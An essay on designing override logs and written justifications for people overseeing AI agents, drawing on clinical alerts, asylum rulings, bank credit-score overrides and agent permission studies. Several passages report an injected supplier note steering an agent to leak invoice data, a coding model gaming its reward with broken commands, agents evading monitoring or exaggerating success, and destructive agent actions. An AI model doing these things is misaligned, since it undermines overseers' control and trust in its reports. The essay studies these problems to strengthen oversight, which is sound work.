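Boilerplate is harder to spot when it is detailed. In *Paramasamy v. Ashcroft* (2002), an immigration judge had refused asylum to a Tamil woman from Sri Lanka who said soldiers had sexually assaulted her. The judge disbelieved her partly because of how she testified, writing that she had spoken without the pauses one would expect and had shown no emotion except at one point near the end. A reader would assume from this description that the judge had watched her closely.

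The judge in Uthayarosa Paramasamy's asylum case described her in almost exactly the same words as two other asylum seekers that week. In places the decision called her "he", and it accused her of an omission that seems to have come from one of the other cases. The board that heard her first appeal cited the copied passage as a sign of individual attention. On her next appeal, Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that the description might have been accurate for one of the three people, "but which one?" Her court sent the case back for a new hearing.

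The court could see the problem because it had all three decisions. The board had also compared their wording but still dismissed her appeal. A manager who reads override reasons one at a time wouldn't even notice the copying.

### Too many alerts

Riyadh's doctors had an obvious excuse for writing so little. The software issued 323 alerts for every 100 medicines they ordered for inpatients. To give nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin, a doctor had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate-drug warnings. Across the two hospitals, doctors overrode about 4,500 alerts a day. If they had spent 20 seconds writing a proper reason for each, mostly to explain that the software was wrong, it would have taken 25 hours of working time a day.

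Poor alerts are common elsewhere too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) found that prescribers initially accepted 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions, and that most overrides were justified. For instance, the software warned about pairs of blood thinners ordered within 14 days of each other, even when the patient wasn't due to take both at once.

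Doctors who see enough false warnings start to dismiss warnings out of habit and can then miss a true one, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out. Filling in the reason box becomes part of the same habit. A doctor who has clicked "Physician approved override" many times in a day won't write a sentence for the next alert. Riyadh's doctors still paid some attention to the alerts, though. They overrode 95% of the duplicate-drug alerts but only 49% of the "new drug allergy" ones.

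Issuing fewer and better alerts may not be enough to fix this. The Boston practices had already removed many unimportant warnings, and the people there who overrode warnings most often still promised monitoring that mostly didn't happen.

### Writing for a reader who might punish

Some people write little, or write misleadingly, because they worry about who will read their reasons. The safest entry for them is one that nobody can quote against them later. It may be vague, repeat a phrase that passed earlier reviews, or attribute the decision to somebody else.

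Clinicians often attribute the decision to someone else. Entries in Riyadh included "as order by consultant dr." and "allowed by doctor". In Boston, 6 of the 18 typed explanations were that another clinician had recommended the drug. Doctors commenting on the kidney disease alert also commonly passed responsibility to another doctor. Many of these statements were probably true, since junior doctors do prescribe on a consultant's instructions, so they are weak evidence of fear.

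The asylum case suggests another motive. Appeal courts rarely question a judge's description of how a witness behaved, so a judge who wanted her decisions to survive an appeal would have good reason to rely on such descriptions and to reuse one that had worked. McKeown didn't accuse the asylum judge of this, but did fear that the copied passages showed a predisposition to disbelieve the applicants.

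Written justifications can differ greatly from events when the writer may face consequences, as reports by American immigration agents show. In November 2025 a federal judge, Sara Ellis, compared agents' accounts of their use of force in Chicago with video recordings. ABC 7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force* describes an incident in which agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them. Ellis wrote that the video showed agents throwing tear gas first, then taking a protester's bicycle and throwing it. These agents had far more at stake than a developer who refuses a command, and nobody has shown that overseers falsify their reasons. But the discrepancy came to light only because Ellis could compare the agents' account with a recording.

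Alsaidan and colleagues suggest guaranteeing doctors confidentiality when researchers analyse their entries. That might make people more candid, but it could also make requiring reasons less effective. The antibiotic prompt, which asked for few, specific reasons, probably worked partly because colleagues could see them.

### When people don't know their own reasons

Even an overseer with plenty of time and nothing to fear may write down a reason that isn't the real one, because she doesn't know why she overrode the agent.

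The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment it describes, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they talked about the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation come up with a plausible cause, much as an observer would, rather than finding the actual cause by looking inward.

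In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice the switch and went on to explain their choice, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this confabulation, which differs from lying because the speaker believes the explanation.

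These were trivial choices, and people may know much more about decisions that they have thought through. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which uses this research to question explanations written by AI, accepts that what people say about their thinking can be useful data, depending on how they came to say it. The developer who says No because she remembers the finance report probably knows why, since she had the fact in mind when she clicked. The engineer who feels uneasy about a command is more like the shoppers, and may not know why. The command may have resembled one that caused an outage last year, or she may have been tired of the agent. If she has to give a reason, she will write one that sounds respectable.

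This problem would remain even with a shorter queue or a friendlier manager. A reader can partly avoid it by treating the reason as a claim about the world instead of an account of the overseer's thinking. A colleague can check whether the finance report reads from that folder, and the answer matters regardless of what first made the overseer hesitate.

### Letting a machine write it

An overseer who doesn't want to write a reason can now have a language model write it. Judge Ellis noticed an example in the Chicago recordings. *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) describes a footnote in the judge's opinion about an immigration agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report.

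American courts decide whether force was justified largely from the point of view of the officer at the time. Ian Adams, a criminologist, told Lauer that courts need "the specific thoughts of that specific officer". ChatGPT had no way of knowing those thoughts, so it could only describe what an officer in such a scene might plausibly have seen and thought. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* argues more generally that a model may give a coherent explanation of someone's choice without identifying what led to it.

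Suppose the developer clicks No and has the agent fill in the box for her. It might write that the folder could contain data that other processes still depend on. This reason is sensible and well phrased, but it would fit almost any deletion request. It doesn't mention the finance report because the agent never knew about it. A reader can dismiss "CCCC" at a glance, but would have to investigate the folder to discover that this sentence is boilerplate too.

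Fluent text used to be some evidence of effort, for a reason the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is informative if people who lack the quality it is supposed to show find it harder to produce. An overseer who has examined a command can write something specific about it in a few seconds, while one who hasn't must examine it or invent something, so specific reasons come mostly from people who looked.

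Specific reasons are weaker evidence of checking when they take no effort to write. In a hypothetical example, overseers properly check 60% of the actions they refuse, and write a specific reason for 80% of the refusals they checked and 10% of the ones they didn't. Out of 100 refusals, 52 have a specific reason, and the overseer checked 48 of those, so a reader who sees a specific reason can be 92% confident that the overseer checked the action. If a model then supplies a specific-sounding reason for all 100, that confidence falls to 60%, the same as it would be without reading the log.

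Something similar has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with a written proposal. Before language models spread, employers valued proposals closely tailored to the job. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

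In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Among proposals written with it, better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job, and employers largely stopped paying for it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between tailoring a cover letter and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52% after the AI writing tool arrived. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers turned instead to workers' track records, which are harder to fake. An overseer who examines every command and writes her own reasons could lose credibility in the same way, once her manager suspects that everyone's reasons come from a model.

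The damage to hiring is less certain. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market without informative proposals, the most able fifth of workers win 19% fewer jobs. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool's launch, a result they regard as preliminary.

The same thing has happened in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. Complex writing used to go with better papers, but among papers written with the help of language models, it now goes with worse ones.

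Overseers may not correct the reasons a model drafts for them. Most of the workers on Freelancer.com sent their AI-written letters with little or no editing, although those who spent longer on them were more likely to get the job. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled text, some with suggestions from a model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident in their work, but were no faster. An overseer given a ready-made reason to approve may well adopt it too, and come to believe it was her own.

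AI drafting reduces the effort of writing a reason, so by McLaughlin and Spiess's formula the overseer should drop fewer correct overrides. But Tao and colleagues' students presumably caught more flawed suggestions because they had to think of a reason, and an overseer can generate one with a button without thinking about the case. No experiment has compared AI-drafted reasons with reasons people write themselves.

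Whether a reason written by a model is true depends largely on what the overseer gives it. If a developer types "finance uses this" and the model turns that into a clear sentence naming the folder and the command, the log records her real reason for very little work. If she only rejects the action, the model has to make up a reason.

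## What is different about overseeing AI agents?

Most people in the studies so far judged one recommendation at a time, such as a doctor considering a prescription or a judge considering a defendant's bail. An agent works through a task in many small steps, and its overseer may have to approve several before she can tell where they lead.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers typed about 229,000 prompts, and the agents made 2 million tool calls (single operations such as reading a file or running a command), or roughly nine per prompt. In Claude Code, the typical turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

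### Harmless steps and harmful results

A step can look harmless and still complete something that the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions that an attacker planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Later the agent asks permission to send the file, "report.csv", to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the permission prompt gives no reason to refuse.

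Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
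| Those details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw more were better at telling bad requests from good ones. *d′*, the measure of this ability in signal detection theory, rises from about 1.3 in the first row to 1.8 in the last. We can be less sure that arranging the facts helped, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

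Requiring a written reason wouldn't have supplied the missing history. Someone who saw only the short description might have written "approved recipient", which is true but doesn't address the problem.

Many real approval prompts give users little information about what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a developer who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

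Some effects of an agent's actions are permanent. The incidents in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another that attempted changes to a live database. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people consider whether they could undo an action, and they recommend that prompts show whether it can be undone. At present the overseer often has to work this out herself, sometimes in a hurry. "I'm not going to read anything," said one interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work.

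An agent can also argue for its own proposals, for example by saying that the user has already approved something similar. Claude Code has an automated check that can approve or block actions on the user's behalf, and Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The check receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions. When it was also given the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on a test of overeager behaviour. But a human overseer usually sees the agent's explanation, which may be the easiest thing on the screen to read.

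### What people do at the prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the fullest figures on how people respond to these requests. In it, Anthropic announced that the automated check would replace most approval prompts for many users, so the company had an interest in showing that people review commands badly.

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. The two rates also measure different things, because people may reject a plan over taste. Still, the plan rejections suggest that users will disagree with an agent when they have something they can evaluate. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, mostly once the agent had finished a piece of work, but interrupted it in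 only 4.5% of turns.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%.

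The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had no data to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Each saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, so testers with long sessions may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't separate poor judgement from a general readiness to click Yes.

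Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate, they would still approve most of them.

Other studies suggest that people approve requests without examining them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's request. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

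The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, often because it treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Three notes or ninety-seven

Suppose the developer sees 100 prompts a day and rejects 3% of them. She would write three notes if she had to explain each override, and 97 if she had to explain each approval. In Tao and colleagues' study, students took about 20 seconds longer per decision when they had to give reasons. At that pace, three notes take a minute and 97 take more than half an hour, which gives an organisation an obvious reason to require notes only for overrides.

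But the common failure in Anthropic's test was an unexamined approval, and a requirement to give reasons only for overrides doesn't cover approvals. Over 100 working days, the developer would see 10,000 prompts. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and she blocks 13.6% of those, she would block one or two dangerous commands and approve the other eight or nine. The override log would gain 300 reasons but contain nothing about the dangerous commands she approved.

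McLaughlin and Spiess's formula also implies that requiring written reasons for overrides makes approving a command less work relative to overriding it. This matters when an overseer is unsure about a command and has another 60 to review.

She can also stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If organisations demanded 97 notes a day, many more people would presumably stop the prompts, and they would then have no decisions to give reasons for.

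### How the work wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while checking each step, following the overall plan and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, she loses track of what it is doing and begins to rely on shortcuts. For example, she may assume that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

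Over a longer period, she may also lose the skills she needs to recognise a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare times she has to step in.

Mitchell and co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. Their paper argues from other people's research, much of it about chatbots or older kinds of automation. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits what they say about fatigue, but a single session can't show whether overseers lose skills over months.

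About a third (33.6%) of Salerno and colleagues' participants who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring", the interviewee said. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the volume of work grows with the number of agents, and that reviewers can stop examining it properly long before anything visibly fails.

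### Asking the agent what would reverse its choice

If overseers can't explain 97 approvals a day, the agent could do more of the explaining. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important choice in work delegated to an agent should come with a record of the evidence that would reverse it. The record would also list the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it and the agent's confidence.

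For the developer's folder, the agent might write, "Delete the folder, because no code in this project refers to it. If a report outside the project reads from it, keep it." The developer knows about such a report, so she can see that the condition applies and easily write her reason for overriding. Someone who knew nothing about the finance team would at least learn to ask whether any outside report reads from the folder.

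The condition has to specify what would change the decision. Lumbroso checked ten such statements from his own projects and found that all ten described what would be lost by reversing the decision. A statement such as "if this is wrong, we lose a week restoring the files" may be accurate, but it doesn't help the overseer find out whether the decision is wrong.

An agent could also make up a plausible condition that had nothing to do with its choice. Lumbroso suggests testing for this by having someone who took no part in the work read the record and predict whether a particular change in the task would alter the agent's choice. The same model then receives the original task twice, with and without the change. If, according to the record, an outside report would lead the agent to keep the folder, but the model still proposes deleting it when the task mentions such a report, the stated condition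 may be false. The mismatch could also have another cause, such as missing context, so somebody would have to investigate.

Lumbroso hasn't yet run the test, and his examples come from his own work. The proposal also gives tired overseers more to read. Its main attraction is that approvals come with a checkable reason that the overseer doesn't have to write.

Lumbroso would require reasons for human discretion too. As a warning, he cites Virginia's risk assessment, whose recommendations judges could ignore without recording why. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso accepts that this doesn't show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap. Kentucky's experience with bail suggests that brief reasons might not have narrowed it.

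### What a written reason can teach

A reason for an override can be useful immediately, because the agent can read it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. A refusal without a reason leaves it unclear whether the user objects to one action or to the whole approach. If the developer only refuses the deletion, the agent might reasonably try moving the folder, which would also break the finance report. If she adds "the finance report reads from this folder", the agent has the information it needs to leave the folder where it is.

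An agent can also keep corrections for later. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores developers' corrections as short notes and retrieves the relevant ones for new tasks. It separately uses their approvals and refusals to learn when to ask permission. In a small test with invented decisions from a cautious developer, Hedwig asked for approval at all four points where another model judged that it should. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written into its instructions, asked at two. But with a developer who wanted few interruptions, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions.

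It is riskier for an agent to learn from approvals than from corrections. The test treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer questions. Claude Code's users as a group have a rate of 97%, well above that threshold. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so an agent that learned from them could remove the prompts just when its overseer had stopped reading.

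Developers can also use written feedback to train AI models. A simple reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a written comment can also locate the error, name the rule the model broke or suggest a correction. In one of their methods, the model makes an attempt, receives a critique and tries again. The model is then trained to produce the improved answer without the critique. On puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, this worked better than training on rewards alone, but the critiques came from another model, not from busy people.

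Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used real users' messages. In their example, someone asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The method calculates, for each word of the model's answer,

log [*P*(word, given the conversation and the user's reply) / *P*(word, given the conversation alone)].

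The unnecessary words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so they get a negative value and training discourages them. Training encourages words that become more likely, which get a positive value. After training on about 14,000 conversations selected by researchers for useful feedback, one model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced a smaller gain, and performance on difficult prompts slipped.

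Replies unrelated to the model's answer produced values close to zero. Meaningless override reasons like the Riyadh doctors' "CCCC" would probably teach a model little too. Nobody in either study trained a model on compulsory override reasons, and it isn't clear that developers need them. Baumann and colleagues' users often supplied corrections and failure reports in ordinary conversation, without having to fill in a form.

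Requiring reasons only for overrides would also skew what developers learn. They would get explanations of the errors that overseers caught, but the errors that overseers missed would be recorded as approvals.

### Training an agent to avoid overrides

Developers could ignore the written reasons and reward an agent whenever nobody overrides it. The agent might then improve, but it might also learn to do things that people are less likely to override.

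Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has seen something close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In one trial, users kept slightly more of the model's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages. But Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring.

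An agent that lost points for overrides could find similar ways to avoid them. It might split a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless, as in the invoice example, or put a dangerous command inside a script with an ordinary name. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe how this could become a cycle. A tired overseer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, training rewards the agent for producing them, and the next overseer sees even less that would make her stop and look. They present this as a risk, and nobody has shown the full cycle in a working product. Some of the behaviour already occurs, whatever its cause. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found serious attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%.

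The override rate would be a poor training signal because overseers approve dangerous commands almost as often as routine ones. If an agent earned a point for every approval, then going by Anthropic's test, a dangerous command would earn the point about 86% of the time, and about 95% of the time once the overseer had seen 50 prompts. The average prompt would earn it 97% of the time.

Written reasons could make the lesson from a refusal more precise. For example, "the finance report reads from this folder" identifies a fact that the agent should have checked. But reasons can also teach the wrong thing. Kleine Buening and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish a helpful correction from one that pushes a model towards unsafe behaviour. A tired overseer might refuse a harmless request and type "stop asking me about every file", and an agent trained on that reason would learn to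 ask less often.

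## How should an override log be designed?

Nobody has tested a complete override log for an AI agent, so designers have to borrow from other fields. The most established model comes from banks, which record when staff override a credit score and later compare those decisions with what happened to the loans.

### How banks track overrides

A bank that uses credit scores normally lends to applicants who reach a cut-off score and refuses the rest, but staff can override the score in either direction. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks, defines both kinds of override in a manual for bank examiners. The chapter *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, calls an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the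 cut-off whom the bank approved, and the high-side rate is the share above it whom the bank refused.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gives an example of override tracking in *Credit Card Lending*, part of its handbook for examiners. These are three rows from that example.

| Credit score | Approved | Refused | Approved loans that went bad |
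|---|---|---|---|
| 650–674 | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
| 600–624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |

The cut-off in this example appears to be 650. The OCC expects overrides just below the cut-off to turn out better than ordinary approvals just above it, presumably because staff picked those applicants for a favourable fact the score left out. Here the overrides turned out worse (8% against 5%), so the staff's reasons for approving them weren't good enough.

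The bank can't run the same check on high-side overrides, because an applicant it refused has no loan to repay. Similarly, overseers who refuse an agent's action can't see how it would have turned out.

Banks also record why staff departed from the score. The FDIC distinguishes three types of override: informational, where the bank learns something the score didn't include; policy, where management has set a special rule; and intuitional, where someone relies on their own judgement. According to the OCC, banks typically track how overrides perform by reason, approving analyst, channel and score band. Managers can then adjust the scoring model. For example, if applicants whom staff approved because of a particular fact keep repaying, the model should probably include that fact.

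Bank examiners worry about both too many and too few departures from the rules. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) says a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score", though a temporary rise may be justified while staff get used to a new system. The OCC adds that excessive overrides may indicate illegal discrimination. The FDIC also treats a near-absence of exceptions as a warning sign, because the lending policy may be too vague for anyone to break.

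These handbooks set out what supervisors look for, but they don't contain evidence that tracking overrides led to better lending. American supervisors have recently asked for less tracking. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) required national banks to review how overrides performed. The OCC withdrew that bulletin in April 2026 with *Model Risk Management* (2026), which introduced new guidance from three regulators. The full text of the guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers user feedback and tracking exceptions but has no passage on overrides. It isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks have to work out their own controls for agents. Some other regulators require more. The Central Bank of Bahrain, for example, requires banks to say who may approve overrides of a credit rating model and to track how those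 overrides perform.

An override log for an agent can copy the banks' basic method of sorting overrides by reason and checking each kind against the facts. This is easier for banks, though, because they make thousands of similar decisions and learn that a loan was a mistake when the borrower stops paying.

### Stop first, explain later

An overseer should be able to stop an agent with one click and give her reason afterwards. An agent at an approval prompt waits while she types. But if an agent runs without prompts and is, for example, deleting files, requiring her to write a reason first would let it delete more before she could stop it.

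If an overseer can give her reason after the override, she never has to choose between finishing a sentence and preventing damage. The effort of writing remains, because she knows that she will have to write something later. This is an inference, since nobody has compared overseers who explain before an override with overseers who explain after it.

The kidney disease alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* shows the problems that can arise when people must respond before they can continue. It appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. One doctor wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA [alert] THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Doctors deferred 14.6% of the alerts by choosing "remind me next visit", which required no justification, and some may have done so to avoid giving one. In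 four cases a doctor seems to have prescribed a drug by mistake, and earlier research links such errors to alerts that people can't get past without responding.

A reason written later is less reliable. The overseer may forget what she saw, or "remember" a warning sign that wasn't there, as the airline pilots did. She may also learn how things turned out and adjust her account. The tool could ask for the reason by the end of the working day, record when she wrote it, and then lock the text so that she can add to it but not replace it. If she never writes one, the override should stand and the field should stay empty, because an empty field is more useful to a reader than "CCCC".

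### Reasons for approvals

A log that records reasons only for refusals leaves out the errors people missed, so some approvals need reasons too. Tao and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that people catch more errors when they must explain both approvals and refusals, at least over eight decisions in a classroom. It is an inference from that result that explaining only some approvals would also help. This may be wrong, because when Hoffmann and colleagues made people justify randomly chosen judgements, their accuracy didn't improve.

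The argument for requiring notes on only a sample of approvals is mainly practical. The developer approves about 97 prompts a day. If the tool asks her to explain one approval in 20, she writes roughly five extra notes, which takes less than two minutes at the students' pace and gives a reader some approvals to check. If the tool selects an approval only after she clicks Yes, and holds the action while she writes, she can't tell in advance which approvals she will have to explain.

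However, a random sample of approvals will probably include few or no dangerous commands. In the earlier example, the developer approves eight or nine dangerous commands among about 9,700 approvals over 100 working days, and a one-in-20 sample would more likely than not contain none of them. The organisation should therefore also require a reason for every approval of a high-stakes action, such as deleting data that has no backup, paying a new recipient or refusing somebody a benefit. The antibiotic trial supports this fairly directly, because it also required a reason for going ahead with something that a rule advised against.

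Requiring a reason for high-stakes approvals deliberately pushes people towards refusing. Under McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, if a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, an overseer who never has to write anything blocks any action that she thinks has more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. If explaining an approval is as bad for her as a wrongful override, and explaining a refusal later is half as bad, that threshold falls to about 4.5%. The lower threshold may suit the deletion of a database, but if the requirement applied to every command, she would stop a lot of good work.

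Someone also has to decide which actions are high-stakes. A rule based on the command's name will miss a dangerous command inside an ordinary-looking script, and the agent shouldn't classify its own actions, because it could avoid scrutiny by describing them as routine. Bank guidance is little help in choosing which approvals to examine, because a bank can track repayments on every loan it approves and so has less need of a sample.

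### What should the form ask?

An override log should include the question "What did you know that the agent didn't?" rather than the instruction "Justify your refusal", which invites the overseer to defend herself. The answer should be a fact about the case, such as that the finance report uses the folder. Someone else can check that fact, and an engineer may be able to give the agent access to it. This recommendation is inferred mainly from the hospital records, where reviewers could check specific reasons but not general ones.

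This question doesn't fit every override. The agent may have had all the facts and broken a spending limit, or the overseer may have changed her mind about what she wants. Or she may have nothing more than a hunch. The banks' category of intuitional overrides suggests a way to deal with hunches, which is to let people say honestly that they had one. A short menu could offer these choices:

- The agent lacked a fact.
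- The action breaks a rule or limit.
- The request came at the wrong time or to the wrong person.
- I've changed what I want.
- It looks wrong, but I can't say why.

After a few months, a reviewer could see how often the hunches were right. But the last choice could become the quickest way to close the form, as "Physician approved override" did in Riyadh. If people start using it for most overrides, the organisation should find out why before removing it, because without it people may just pick a less honest reason.

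The menu should include a free-text box, because its writers can't foresee every fault. In the kidney disease study, doctors could choose "other" or one of four specific reasons: they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, order a different dose, discuss the matter with the patient or review the chart. All four described what the doctor would do next, so a doctor who thought the alert itself was wrong could record this only in a comment.

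The doctors' comments revealed three kinds of fault:

- **The alert came at the wrong time.** "Never met him yet. This field is too early," wrote one doctor, whose visit with the patient hadn't begun.
- **It went to the wrong person.** Some doctors wrote that they weren't the patient's primary care physician, or that a specialist was managing the condition.
- **It concerned the wrong patient or the wrong drug.** One comment was "Does not have CKD", meaning chronic kidney disease, the condition the alert was about. Others reported that the patient had already reacted badly to the recommended medicine.

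Most overrides came with only a menu entry, but the comments suggest specific fixes, such as showing the alert later in the visit or checking first who is responsible for the patient. The researchers concluded that the alert's timing had been a major problem, and proposed alerts that don't interrupt doctors and a separate alert for referrals to a kidney specialist.

They don't report making any of these changes, however. The study is direct evidence that comments can expose faults a menu misses, but it is still an inference that comments lead to a better tool. The study cites an earlier paper, *Cranky comments*, on using irritated free-text reasons to detect malfunctions in alerts. A rude comment in an override log may be more useful than a polite one if it describes what went wrong.

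### A reader who answers

Somebody has to read the reasons, and overseers should know who that is. The reader needs to understand the agent's work and have enough authority to get the agent changed. When the developer writes about the finance report, the reader might reply, "Thanks. The agent now checks which reports use a folder before it proposes deleting it." Or the reader might tell her that the finance team moved to another source last year, which would save her from repeating a mistaken override.

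The case for replying to overseers' reasons is inferred, because nobody seems to have tested whether replies make overseers more careful or more informative. Accountability tends to be more useful when the reader is knowledgeable and has a legitimate reason for asking, and Stiglitz's experiments suggest that giving reasons affects people mainly when somebody will review them. The FDIC has examiners verify that a bank's managers review override reports, but that doesn't require the managers to write back to the analysts.

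The reader's time is easier to estimate. Twenty developers who each refuse three actions a day write 60 reasons. If each reason takes a minute, the reader needs an hour a day, and the sampled approvals would add another hour and 40 minutes. The reader could save time by answering similar entries together, but an organisation that can't spare anyone to read the log should ask for fewer reasons.

It is also better to keep the log out of individual performance ratings. An overseer who knows that a manager will count her overrides or grade her written reasons has a motive to override less often and to write whatever protects her. The veterans' appeals board, which also used its reviews to calculate its accuracy rate, is a cautionary example only by analogy, so the support for this choice is also inferred.

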